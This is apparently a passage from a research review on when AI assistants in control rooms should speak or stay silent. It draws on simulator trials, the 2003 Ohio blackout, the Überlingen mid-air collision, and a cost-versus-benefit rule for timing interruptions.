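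The sources in that experiment were real and mostly accurate, so a wrong answer often contradicted the sources it linked to. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the evidence seems to support a wrong answer. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its citations, judge whether the citations supported it, and answer again.

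Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant, which led them to fix 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. The harm was concentrated in cases where a citation looked convincing. When physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more inclined to see a citation as support. The risk still carries over easily to a plant assistant, which could quote a genuine page of the operating instructions for a different pump. Operators could check a live reading shown beside the message more quickly than a document, at least for claims about the current state of the plant.

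### Training on its failures

Warning people that an assistant makes mistakes isn't enough. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary in the medical publication NEJM Clinician, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, who did significantly worse than the rest. The errors did harm despite the course, but the trial can't show whether the course reduced that harm, because all the physicians had taken it. Dixon and colleagues' students also knew which mistakes their aid would make, but this didn't protect them from the effects of those mistakes.

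Experience with corrected mistakes looks more promising. In a study by Jones and colleagues, four wrong answers from an adviser, each corrected immediately, were enough to make most students resist a fifth when they felt sure of themselves. When they were unsure, students still followed the adviser 61% of the time. This matters for control rooms because operators will presumably consult an assistant mostly when they are unsure.

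Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, showed air traffic controllers two kinds of AI agent directing simulated traffic. Their preliminary findings suggest that controllers need to see how an agent reached its decisions before they can trust it, but also want decisions that make sense in live operations and that a competent professional might have made. Controllers can apply these criteria without waiting for a collision, though an agent with a sound but unfamiliar plan might fail them.

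*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a study of how controllers keep reassessing their colleagues and tools, recommends training on what AI agents do well and badly, and continuous monitoring once the agents are in use. A simulator would suit the training because instructors can plant an error, such as a report of a valve check that never took place, and reveal it minutes later. After training, the control room would have to record each warning and tell crews how it turned out. If a warning concerned a line failure that never happened, engineers would need to simulate the failure on a model of the grid to find out whether the predicted overload would have followed.

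## When does silence do more harm than an interruption?

Silence does more harm than an interruption when the operator has no other sign of a problem and still has time to act. Silence is also dangerous when a monitoring system has stopped working and the operator assumes nothing is wrong. An assistant that is quiet by default makes that mistake easier, because operators expect it to be silent even when it is working. In the early 2000s, a blackout and a midair collision both followed failures of this kind in ordinary alarms and telephones.

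### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, relied on software that sounded an alarm and posted a message when important equipment changed state or passed a limit. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm program probably stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. Nothing alerted the operators to the fault.

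The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements. The operators could have searched their displays for changes by hand, but they didn't know they needed to.

| Time | On the grid and the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarms stop | Nobody appears to react |
| 14:27 | A line shared with American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, disconnects and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32; FirstEnergy has seen nothing |
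| 14:54 | The backup alarm computer fails | An automatic page goes to IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP phones again; the operator replies that without alarms he sees no problem |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line fails | Within four minutes, calls come from two power stations, another FirstEnergy control centre and MISO, the regional coordinator |
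| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line fails | The blackout begins to spread |

For 88 minutes, the operators relied on silent alarms and discounted what people told them. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported that his meters were bouncing around and said, "I know something ain't right". FirstEnergy's staff began to suspect trouble, but thought it was on someone else's system. They also rarely shared clues with each other, and one of them worked across the hall.

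There were also signs of the computer fault. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines, and the task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported it. IT staff restarted the main computer at 15:08, saw from its diagnostics that every program was running, and assumed they had fixed it. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and the IT staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms had come back.

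When the operator reported the fault at 15:42, Sammis-Star was 24 minutes from failing. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that failure could have prevented the wider blackout. It also estimated from its modelling that a cut of 500 to 1,000 megawatts would have been enough before 15:41. Instead, more than 508 generating units shut down, and tens of millions of people lost power.

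Working alarms might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for such an emergency and the company had let trees grow into its lines. But the trees also made alarms more valuable. The Harding-Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree, so an operator watching for overloads would have had no reason to expect it to fail.

A conversational assistant could have helped or made things worse, depending on its data source. If an operator had asked at 15:19 whether any lines were out, an assistant connected to the switch readings could have named the Harding-Chamberlin line. One connected only to the alarm log would have found no entry and might have wrongly answered that all lines were in service.

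### Zurich, 1 July 2002

A Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The German air accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) found several causes, including night staffing and inconsistent rules about cockpit collision warnings. Faults in the controller's warning and telephone systems also prevented information from reaching him.

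Technicians were working on the computers that night. At 21:13 (all times are UTC) they switched the controller's radar to a fallback mode, and he didn't know that this mode had no visual conflict alert. The memorandum announcing the fallback mode didn't list what would be lost, and the person who briefed the controllers didn't mention the loss either. The controllers hadn't read the notices, but the BFU thought this made relatively little difference, since the notices didn't describe how the work would affect their equipment.

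The alert would have appeared on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. He had until 21:33:49 to tell the passenger jet to descend and keep the aircraft properly separated, so he would have had about 45 seconds to respond. He gave the instruction a minute too late, after dealing with a delayed Airbus at the next desk and trying to phone the airport where it was due to land.

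He couldn't get through because the technicians had switched off the direct telephone lines and the backup was faulty. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident, attributes the backup's failure to incorrect programming. The controller had at first refused to give up the direct lines, but he agreed after a departing manager assured him they would be back in about 15 minutes and the backup was available.

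Nobody told the neighbouring control centres. Software in Karlsruhe detected the conflict at 21:33:24, and controllers there tried eleven times to reach Zurich. The direct lines started working again about a minute before the collision and rang, but the Zurich controller didn't answer. The BFU considered it very probable that he ignored the ringing because nobody had told him the telephones were working again.

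A spoken alert still worked through a separate loudspeaker. It announced the conflict 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the room heard it. The controller had already told the passenger jet to descend, so hearing the alert probably wouldn't have helped. But the system didn't repeat alerts or require anyone to acknowledge them, so an earlier one could also have gone unheard.

A broken hotline can go unnoticed for years because it is easy to mistake for one that nobody has needed to use. In May 2025, a senior FAA official confirmed that a hotline between the Pentagon and the civilian controllers at Reagan National Airport had been out of order since March 2022 (Fortune, 2025). The two sides could still use ordinary landlines, but the FAA found out about the fault only after a near miss.

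### Three meanings of silence

An assistant may say nothing because nothing is wrong, because it is unsure, or because it has failed. An operator looking at an empty message window can't tell which.

MISO's software went through two of these states on the day of the blackout. Every five minutes, a program normally fitted the latest measurements to a model of the grid, and another used the result to look for dangerous failures. At about 12:15 the measurements and the model disagreed too much for the result to be usable, which is a form of being unsure. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to find the cause, fixed the problem, then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. With the program not running, a colleague might have taken the lack of warnings for good news. After staff restored the automatic runs at about 14:40, the program again failed to find a solution because its model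 included a line that was out of service. Everything was working properly by 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

The difference matters even for an assistant that rarely breaks down. When the assistant in the previous section's example is working, about one in 3,800 of its silent checks misses a problem. When it is broken, it stays silent whether or not there is a problem, so the chance of an unreported problem rises to one in 200, the rate at which problems occur.

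With one check every five minutes, a fault lasting 88 minutes would span 17 checks. If problems occur independently, the chance of at least one during that time is about 8%, while the chance of a missed problem when the assistant is working is less than 0.5%. The danger in Ohio was greater because each line that failed put more load on the others.

### Showing that a quiet system works

A small sign on the screen can show that an assistant is running, but it has to test the right thing. The scrolling charts in Ohio showed only that the paper was moving, and the computer's diagnostics showed only that the alarm program had started. A better test would send an artificial event through the whole system every few minutes, check that a message came out at the other end, and display the time of the last success.

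Glancing at this sign for one second every five minutes would take an operator about two and a half minutes in a 12-hour shift. The flat lines in Ohio suggest that people can't be counted on to look. A separate program that interrupts the operator when the test fails is safer, and it would send one message per fault as long as the test is reliable. FirstEnergy had no such program. A later NERC standard calls for each regional reliability coordinator to have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails. Notifying the operators is essential, since FirstEnergy's computers paged only the IT staff.

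A spoken "all clear" every hour would take even less time, about a minute and a half per shift at eight seconds each. But it could make an operator forget a deferred task they were trying to remember, and a routine message isn't worth that risk.

The sign also needs a separate state for when the assistant can't make a reliable assessment, such as "Can't assess the northern lines: measurements disagree". Operators can then check those lines themselves or ask a neighbouring operator. Frequent sounds would be disruptive, so if this happens twenty times a shift, the sign should change silently unless the change affects something the operator is about to rely on.

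Operators also need to know what the assistant monitors. MISO had a tool for monitoring key groups of lines, but it didn't cover the Harding-Chamberlin line, and MISO discovered that line's failure only that evening. An assistant could state its scope at the start of each shift, which might take half a minute to read, and send another message whenever the scope changes. These messages should describe the consequence rather than the technical state. In Zurich, "No visual conflict alerts until 03:00" would have been far more useful than "fallback mode".

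Designers can provide a log of problems that the assistant detects but decides not to mention. The assistant in the earlier example produced about eight messages per shift, nearly all false alarms. If it logged them all, the operator could choose when to read them, and at ten seconds each they would take about 80 seconds. But an operator who felt obliged to keep checking the log would have another alarm list to watch. It may be better for a supervisor or engineer to review most of the log after the shift and use it to adjust what the assistant reports. A log doesn't help if a problem becomes urgent before anyone reads it, or if the assistant has failed.

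### Warning early or waiting for a question

One argument for early warnings is that operators can't ask about something they haven't noticed. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air navigation safety organisation, gives a similar reason for conflict alerts in its guidelines. Controllers tend to notice and interpret information in ways that fit what they already believe, so they can miss a conflict even when it is on the screen. The alerts are meant to appear up to two minutes before a conflict, without anyone asking.

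EUROCONTROL also cautions that alerts work only if few are unnecessary and they leave enough time to act. Its model policy excludes the alert system from calculations of how much traffic a sector can handle. A centre that follows this policy doesn't accept extra aircraft on the assumption that the software will catch mistakes, so it has more room to cope when the software fails.

The forgotten tasks and false alarms described earlier are reasons for an assistant to speak only when asked. Operators can also choose when to ask a question, while a warning may arrive in the middle of a pilot's readback. If an assistant never volunteers anything, its silence isn't evidence that all is well, so operators have less reason to stop checking for themselves. If it usually warns them, they may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

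This advantage disappears if operators forget which kind of assistant they have, or if the assistant volunteers some kinds of warning but not others. The advantage also wouldn't have helped the Zurich controller, who had no reason to ask about two aircraft he believed were safe.

Early warnings suit events that the operator probably hasn't noticed, that get worse quickly or can't be undone, and that software can detect with few false alarms. Converging aircraft and the loss of a major power line can qualify, and the failure of the alarm system does. It is better to wait for a question before giving explanations, background information or uncertain forecasts with hours to spare, or before raising problems the operator is already handling. Once FirstEnergy's staff knew they were losing lines, for example, a quick answer about how much demand to cut would have been more useful than another announcement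 of each failure.

An early warning can sometimes wait briefly. In Ohio, the Hanna-Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the Harding-Chamberlin line, so an assistant could have let the operator finish a short phone call before reporting the first failure. In Zurich, a one-minute delay would have used up all the time the controller had to keep the aircraft properly separated.

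## Do assistants help operators in simulator trials?

In simulator trials, assistants have helped people deal with simple faults faster. The best-documented assistant made little measurable difference when many alarms arrived at once, and it seems to have left people less aware of what was happening in the plant. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one experiment with engineering students. Air traffic controllers have also tried assistants in simulators, but it is harder to tell from the published results what effect the assistants had.

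### A formaldehyde plant and four groups of students

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin, who used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with one more form of help than the group before.

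| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen | Yes |

In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), participants watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training. Each then handled three faults, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each and always came in the same order.

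The first two faults affected a methanol tank. Nitrogen flows into the tank to keep the pressure up while a pump draws methanol out, and if the pressure drops too far, the tank can implode. In the first fault, the automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and turn down the pump in the meantime. The third fault, in the cooling system, set off a flood of alarms and could have overheated the reactor. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

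The assistant used a model based on the plant's physical equations. In automatic mode, for example, about 4 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour should flow into the tank. If the measured flow was much lower, the model searched for a fault that would explain the difference, projected the plant's state up to ten minutes ahead and selected the actions with the best expected result. For the first fault, it recommended manual control and a flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error, proposed an exact figure, such as 5.6. The assistant used that figure only if it was within the recommended range.

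The advice appeared unprompted, as text in a box beside the alarm list. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the advice could give the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off. The assistant had no language model and didn't take questions, so the experiment tested unrequested advice but not conversation.

### Faster on two faults out of three

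Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 of the participants. The table shows the main statistically significant differences as each form of help was added.

| Change | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms coloured by priority | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Quicker to set the valve | More good results, but fewer excellent ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
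| AI advice added | Quicker to react and recover, fewer alarms | Quicker to react and recover, fewer alarms, less serious consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

The firmest result is that people responded faster with AI advice. They acted and got the tank's pressure back to normal sooner, so fewer further alarms went off. They also opened fewer procedures for the first fault. But the AI didn't significantly change the share of people who failed to control any of the three faults.

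The differences between paper and on-screen procedures are much weaker. Amazu and colleagues ran 96 tests across the three comparisons, and about five would have reached significance by chance if none of the tools had any effect. The AI's effects on speed were too strong to be chance results, but only three of the 31 tests comparing paper with screen reached significance. Their article is also inconsistent about whether people with on-screen procedures had more or fewer alarms. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, which compares the same two formats, reports that people with paper procedures had slightly better situation awareness and preferred paper.

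### Why the advice did little for the overheating reactor

The results for the reactor fault don't establish that AI advice stops working in an alarm flood, because this fault differed from the others in several ways. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the assistant had no quick remedy to offer and told participants to call the supervisor, watch the reactor's temperature and adjust the cooling. The researchers had also given the assistant a simpler model for this fault, because modelling the whole plant would have taken too much work. Finally, the reactor fault always came last, when participants were nearing the end of a two-hour session.

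With 21 people in each, the groups were also too small to reliably detect anything but a very large change in the failure rate, for better or worse. If half of the people without the AI had let the reactor overheat, the AI would have had to cut that to roughly one in ten for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Colouring the alarms by priority, a much simpler change than adding an AI, did reduce failures in the same alarm flood. The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI, though, because everyone who used it already had coloured alarms.

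In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared people who had AI advice with people who had only on-screen procedures. They report that the AI group became less accurate and felt a higher workload when the alarms flooded in. They suggest that in such situations the software should either take over completely or leave the person to handle the problem manually. That is a strong recommendation to base on this evidence, since Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the same two groups during the reactor fault.

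### Less frustration and less awareness

The experiment measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, participants rated their own understanding and attention on a questionnaire like the one Zhou and colleagues gave to trainee controllers. During each fault, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, a researcher also asked them what was happening, why, and what would change after they acted. The researcher scored each answer from 1 to 5.

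People with and without the AI rated themselves about the same, but those with the AI gave significantly worse answers to the researchers' questions. Abbas and colleagues' abstract lists better situation awareness as a benefit, but their results show it was lower with the AI. One explanation is that people who follow a short list of instructions learn less about the plant than people who work through a full procedure.

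Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. People without the AI had to say which of two alarms they should check first and why, while people with the AI had to say what its advice was about. The AI group's question tests whether someone has read the advice box, not whether they understand the plant. This may also explain why, in Abbas and colleagues' data, people who accepted more of the AI's suggestions scored higher. But everyone got the same last question, about what would change next, and the AI group appears to have done worse on that too. The AI therefore probably reduced awareness, though it is unclear by how much.

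Evidence that the AI reduced workload is also mixed. On a standard workload questionnaire, people with the AI reported significantly less frustration, but mental demand, time pressure, effort and the overall score did not differ significantly. Their heart rates were slightly lower, a borderline result. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the AI had smaller pupils, which usually means less mental effort, but sweated more, which usually means more stress. A later analysis of 41 people, which adjusted for differences at the start, confirmed the pupil result but found no significant change in the other physical measures.

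An operator who restores the pressure quickly without understanding why it fell may be fine if the assistant's diagnosis is right, but is less likely to notice if it is wrong. None of the three faults tested this, because the assistant was supposed to give correct advice every time.

### What people did with the advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that several participants didn't immediately notice that the assistant had made a suggestion. People can therefore miss a silent text box even when a fault is developing and they have little else to do.

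Many of the people with AI advice chose to follow the on-screen procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both and got confused, because the AI shortened steps that the procedure set out in full. When the two seemed to conflict, they stopped using the AI. Some who followed the AI's advice skipped crucial steps and failed to fix the fault.

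This suggests that an assistant should show which steps of the written procedure its advice replaces and which still apply. Nuclear plant crews have to follow written procedures, so advice that resembles the procedure without matching it could cause disputes at a critical time.

Participants also had to press a button to accept each suggestion, and often forgot. The button was purple while a suggestion was waiting and white afterwards. The researchers had added it after early users became agitated and gave up on the AI, but it gave people one more task during a fault.

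Advice from a person had limited effect too. During the reactor fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but they all kept responding to other alarms. An assistant that tells operators to ignore other alarms may be no more effective unless it can also quieten those alarms.

One participant trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. In a study of AI advice, a mistake like this can count as a failure even though it is unrelated to the advice.

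Participants' opinions don't closely match the measured results. When Amazu and colleagues asked how helpful the procedures had been, people with the AI and people with only on-screen procedures gave similar scores for all three faults. For the failed nitrogen supply, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms gave the highest average score, 4.57 out of 5, although the AI group recovered fastest. The question was about the procedures, not the AI, so the scores don't show which tool people liked best. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who ignored the AI, failed, and then gave it a high trust rating, perhaps believing its advice would have worked.

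### Choosing a procedure in a nuclear plant

An earlier nuclear study produced similar gains in speed and also reduced errors. In this 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, which Abbas and colleagues summarise, 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. The students had backgrounds like those of new plant operators and had to pass a qualification test after training. The support system let them filter out irrelevant information and concentrate on important alarms.

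With the system, the students made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide, and their accuracy rose by 18%. They also reported a lower mental workload and preferred having the system. The benefit is more plausible here than it would be for open-ended advice, because computers are good at finding the right procedure among many, and the person can read the chosen procedure before acting on it. But Hsieh and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so we can't tell from this study whether the students understood the plant less well, as the Torino and Dublin participants apparently did.

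### Controllers in a German simulator

DLR, the German Aerospace Center, tested a digital assistant with professional controllers in the DIAL project. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues report in *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* that six controllers took part in August and September 2023, four from Vienna in March 2024, and eight from Germany and France in April 2024. They guided simulated traffic in a sector called Celle, high above northern Germany.

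Not counting training runs, the controllers completed 36 runs without the assistant and 51 with it. Traffic was low in 31 of these runs, high in 35 and very high in 21. Without the assistant, the controllers gave pilots every instruction by voice. With it, they mostly sent text messages over a data link and spoke only in special cases, such as when a passenger fell ill or the data link failed.

The comparison is hard to interpret because sending instructions as text frees a controller from listening to each pilot repeat them, which could reduce workload even if the assistant were useless. To separate the two effects, DLR would need runs with the data link but no assistant.

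The people playing the pilots may also have affected the comparison. In an earlier DLR trial with very heavy traffic, one controller needed four of them. In DIAL, DLR tried to manage with two, who had only a few hours of training. Speech recognition software filled in the controller's instructions for these simulated pilots to check. In March 2024, a wrong recording setting made the controllers' speech so noisy that the software helped little. If the simulated pilots responded slowly as a result, controllers would have had a harder time in the voice runs than in the text runs, and the assistant would have looked better than it was. Helmke and colleagues, who were studying the speech software, don't report whether this happened.

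DLR (2025) says that the project's simulations showed the potential to make air traffic more efficient and safer "while maintaining or reducing the workload of air traffic controllers". That wording could mean that workload fell or that it stayed the same. The claim also covers several new ways of working, including one controller running a sector alone and controllers following particular flights instead of managing a block of airspace.

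Much of the interest in having one controller per sector comes from a shortage of controllers. DLR has developed a virtual partner for controllers working alone, called the Digital Interactive Radar Controller. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers in trials safely handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity, the most traffic it normally accepts.

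This result is impressive for a simulation, but it may not be a safe basis for setting the limit in a real centre, and EUROCONTROL's model policy rules out counting on conflict alerts in this way. A centre that accepted 50 aircraft an hour because of an assistant would be ten over its limit as soon as the assistant stopped working, possibly with only one controller at the desk. A trial could test this by switching the assistant off without warning at the busiest moment.

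In a later project, LOKI, DLR built a digital air traffic controller to serve as an AI team member and studied how controllers and pilots can work safely with AI. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* describes trust and transparency as central aims. Another concept, the Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant (DEMA), would do some tasks by itself and keep the controller informed, taking into account how busy the controller is. Its designers had a group of controllers try some of these ideas in a simulator. Such an assistant needs a way to measure workload while the controller is working.

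### Estimating when someone is struggling

Eye trackers and sensors that measure brain activity can help estimate workload, but operators may find them too intrusive to wear every day. Amazu and colleagues therefore looked at what software could infer from records the control system already keeps, such as how often a person acknowledges alarms, opens procedures or changes screens. They review earlier research at a facility in Halden, Norway, where software classified workload from speech, alarms and use of the displays. It was right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% of the time when trained on a single operator, so an assistant using the better version would misjudge the operator's workload more than a quarter of the time.

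Abbas and colleagues tried to predict failure. They trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations, on second-by-second records of the plant, the alarms and the participant's actions. The model sorted each moment into one of three states. One state appeared only in the runs of people who failed to control the reactor fault, often well before the failure. The researchers report an accuracy of 95.8%.

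That figure is probably weaker evidence about the operator than it seems. The model's inputs included measurements from the plant, and a rising reactor temperature would help predict an overheated reactor whoever was at the controls. Everyone also faced the same fault, so the model may have learned how that fault develops. A better test would be to train it on some faults and try it on others.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use the prediction to warn the operator, propose another course of action, or ask permission to take over. But an operator who is about to fail may already be overloaded, and a request for permission gives them another message to read.

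### How often should the assistant speak?

All of these trials compared working with an assistant to working without one. None gave people the same advice at different rates, or compared an assistant that speaks unasked with one that waits for a question, so they can't show how many messages an operator can handle before the interruptions outweigh the benefits.

The Torino and Dublin experiment was particularly unlikely to reveal harm from interruptions by the assistant. Each participant had one main fault to deal with, and the assistant's advice was about that fault. In a real control room, the same message might arrive while the operator was on the phone about something else. The researchers did interrupt participants with questions during each fault, but they did so in every group, so comparing the groups can't show how those interruptions affected performance.

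There was also too little time for rare mistakes to appear. The 23 people with AI advice together spent at most about 21 hours using the simulator. If messages made someone forget one task every 100 hours, as in the earlier example, there would be about an 80% chance of seeing no forgotten tasks in 21 hours. Trials lasting weeks would also show whether people come to rely on the assistant more or start to ignore it.

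Professionals might respond differently from students. Of the six participants Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one most familiar with the industry relied on the written procedures, while the least familiar relied on the AI. Six people are far too few to establish a pattern, but experienced operators would probably need basic advice less and have more routines that it could disrupt.

A more useful trial could give each licensed operator one of three versions of the same assistant. One version would send every message immediately, another would send only urgent messages, and the third would wait for questions. Each operator could also get ten deferred tasks during a session, like those in Wilson and colleagues' air traffic experiments. With 23 operators per version, researchers would have 230 chances in each group to see whether a message made someone forget a task.

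## How can an assistant weigh a message against the cost of interrupting?

An assistant should speak when the probability that the operator needs the message, multiplied by the benefit of delivering it, is greater than the cost of interrupting at that moment. If an interruption will soon be less disruptive, it may be better to wait. Researchers have measured few of the numbers that a control room assistant would need for this calculation.

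### Cost divided by benefit

The rule comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and offered to add meetings to their calendar. LookOut could act or do nothing, and the person could want help or not, which gave four possible outcomes, each with its own value. The program estimated from the email's text how likely the person was to want help. It used that estimate to calculate the average value of acting and of doing nothing, then chose the option with the higher value.

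For a message to an operator, let p be the probability that the operator needs it, B the benefit of delivering a needed message, and C the cost of the interruption. Suppose the operator pays C whether or not the message turns out to be useful. Speaking is then worth B − C if the operator needs the message and −C otherwise, so its average value is:

p(B − C) + (1 − p)(−C) = pB − C

Silence is worth zero on this scale. The assistant should therefore speak when pB is greater than C, or:

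p > C / B

If a needed message saves 60 seconds and an interruption delays the operator by 6, the assistant should send the message only when the probability that it is needed is above 10%. If the operator is concentrating harder and the interruption causes a 12-second delay, that threshold rises to 20%.

B should include only what the message adds. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, from the same year, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel calculated the benefit of an email alert by comparing sending it with leaving the person to find the email unaided. They called the time between a person's unprompted checks the inspection interval. A controller who scans every aircraft once a minute gains little from a message about one of them, unless the problem is urgent or hard to spot. A message about a reading three screens away could be worth much more.

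The assistant in an earlier example was right in only 9% of its messages. By this rule, it should still speak if a needed message is worth more than about 11 times the cost of an interruption. But false alarms also make people respond more slowly to later warnings, and the formula includes that harm only if the designer adds it to C.

LookOut could also ask whether the person wanted help. Asking was less annoying than acting wrongly but less useful than acting correctly, so the program had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the higher one. Users could instead have it put a red check mark on its icon and show an explanation when they pointed at the mark. In a control room, a silent mark beside an aircraft on the display is a similar compromise.

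### When to wait

Waiting pays as long as:

C(now) − C(later) > p × loss from the delay

C(later) is the expected cost of interrupting at the later time. The loss is multiplied by p because delaying a message does no harm if the operator doesn't need it.

Horvitz and colleagues sorted emails into classes and gave each class a rate at which harm grows with delay. The rate can change over time. An email about a meeting loses value quickly as the meeting approaches, but once the meeting is over, further delay does little harm because little is left to do. A warning about two converging aircraft follows a similar pattern, but the outcome is far worse if it comes too late.

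The message may also become unnecessary, as when the forecast problem went away in the RTE example. C(later) should therefore allow for the chance that the assistant sends nothing.

Language models seem to neglect this comparison when developers simply ask them to decide when to speak. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed group chats to 15 models, which had to choose when to add a useful message. The models sent 46.4% of the messages before anyone in the chat would have wanted them. Relevance was the only reason given in about 93% of the models' written justifications for speaking, and 0.14% considered waiting. Developers can also train a model to choose between speaking and silence, as a later section explains.

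### Two converging aircraft

Suppose software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and the controller hasn't yet acted. Once a minute, the assistant can wait, put a mark beside the aircraft or speak. In this invented example, the disruption from a mark counts as 1 point and the disruption from speech as 10, where one point is worth a second of the controller's time. The controller would miss 40% of marks and 5% of spoken messages.

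The controller is more likely to need the message as the conflict gets closer, because the forecast becomes more certain and a controller who had noticed the problem would probably have acted by then. Delay also becomes more harmful. With eight minutes left, waiting another minute might mean a slightly larger turn for one aircraft, but with two minutes left, it could leave too little time to keep the aircraft properly separated.

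| Time to conflict | Chance the message is needed | Loss from a minute's delay, if needed | Cost of waiting | Cost of a mark | Cost of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 10% | 5 | **0.5** | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 4 minutes | 20% | 50 | 10 | **5** | 10.5 |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 200 | 80 | 33 | **14** |

With four minutes left, for example, waiting has an expected cost of 20% of 50, or 10 points. A mark costs 1 point plus 40% of those 10, because the controller may overlook it, for a total of 5. Speech costs 10 points plus 5% of 10, or 10.5. By this calculation, the assistant should wait at eight minutes, show a mark at four and speak at two. The table slightly understates the cost of waiting, because it leaves out the cost of any message the assistant has to send later.

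Suppose that at two minutes a pilot is reading back an instruction, and talking over the readback would raise the cost of speech from 10 points to 25. Each second of delay adds about 1.3 points. If the readback will end in four seconds, waiting adds about 5 points and saves 15, so the assistant should put up the mark immediately and speak when the pilot finishes. If the pilot is likely to keep talking for more than about 11 seconds, the assistant should speak at once.

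The answer depends heavily on the numbers. If the penalty for speaking were more than 29 points, a mark would be better even at two minutes. A controller who thought that choice reckless would probably be right, and the most likely mistake would be setting the loss too low, at 200 points.

### Breakpoints in the task

The best-studied way to find a good moment to interrupt is to look for a breakpoint, the point between two parts of a task. In 1986, Miyata and Norman argued that people's mental workload drops at breakpoints, so an interruption should do less harm there. *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload* credits their article with inspiring much of the later research.

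*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be the switch from editing code to testing it, a medium one the switch to another file, and a coarse one the switch to an unrelated activity, such as choosing music. By analogy, a plant operator might have a fine breakpoint between two checks and a coarse one at the end of a procedure. The Oasis software monitors a person's computer activity and holds each notification until it detects a breakpoint of the size the sending program requested.

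In Iqbal and Bailey's *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), people resumed work faster and were less annoyed when interruptions came at the breakpoints with the lowest predicted workload. But finding those breakpoints required physiological measurements, which the researchers considered too laborious, so they then tried to predict how disruptive an interruption would be from the structure of the task alone.

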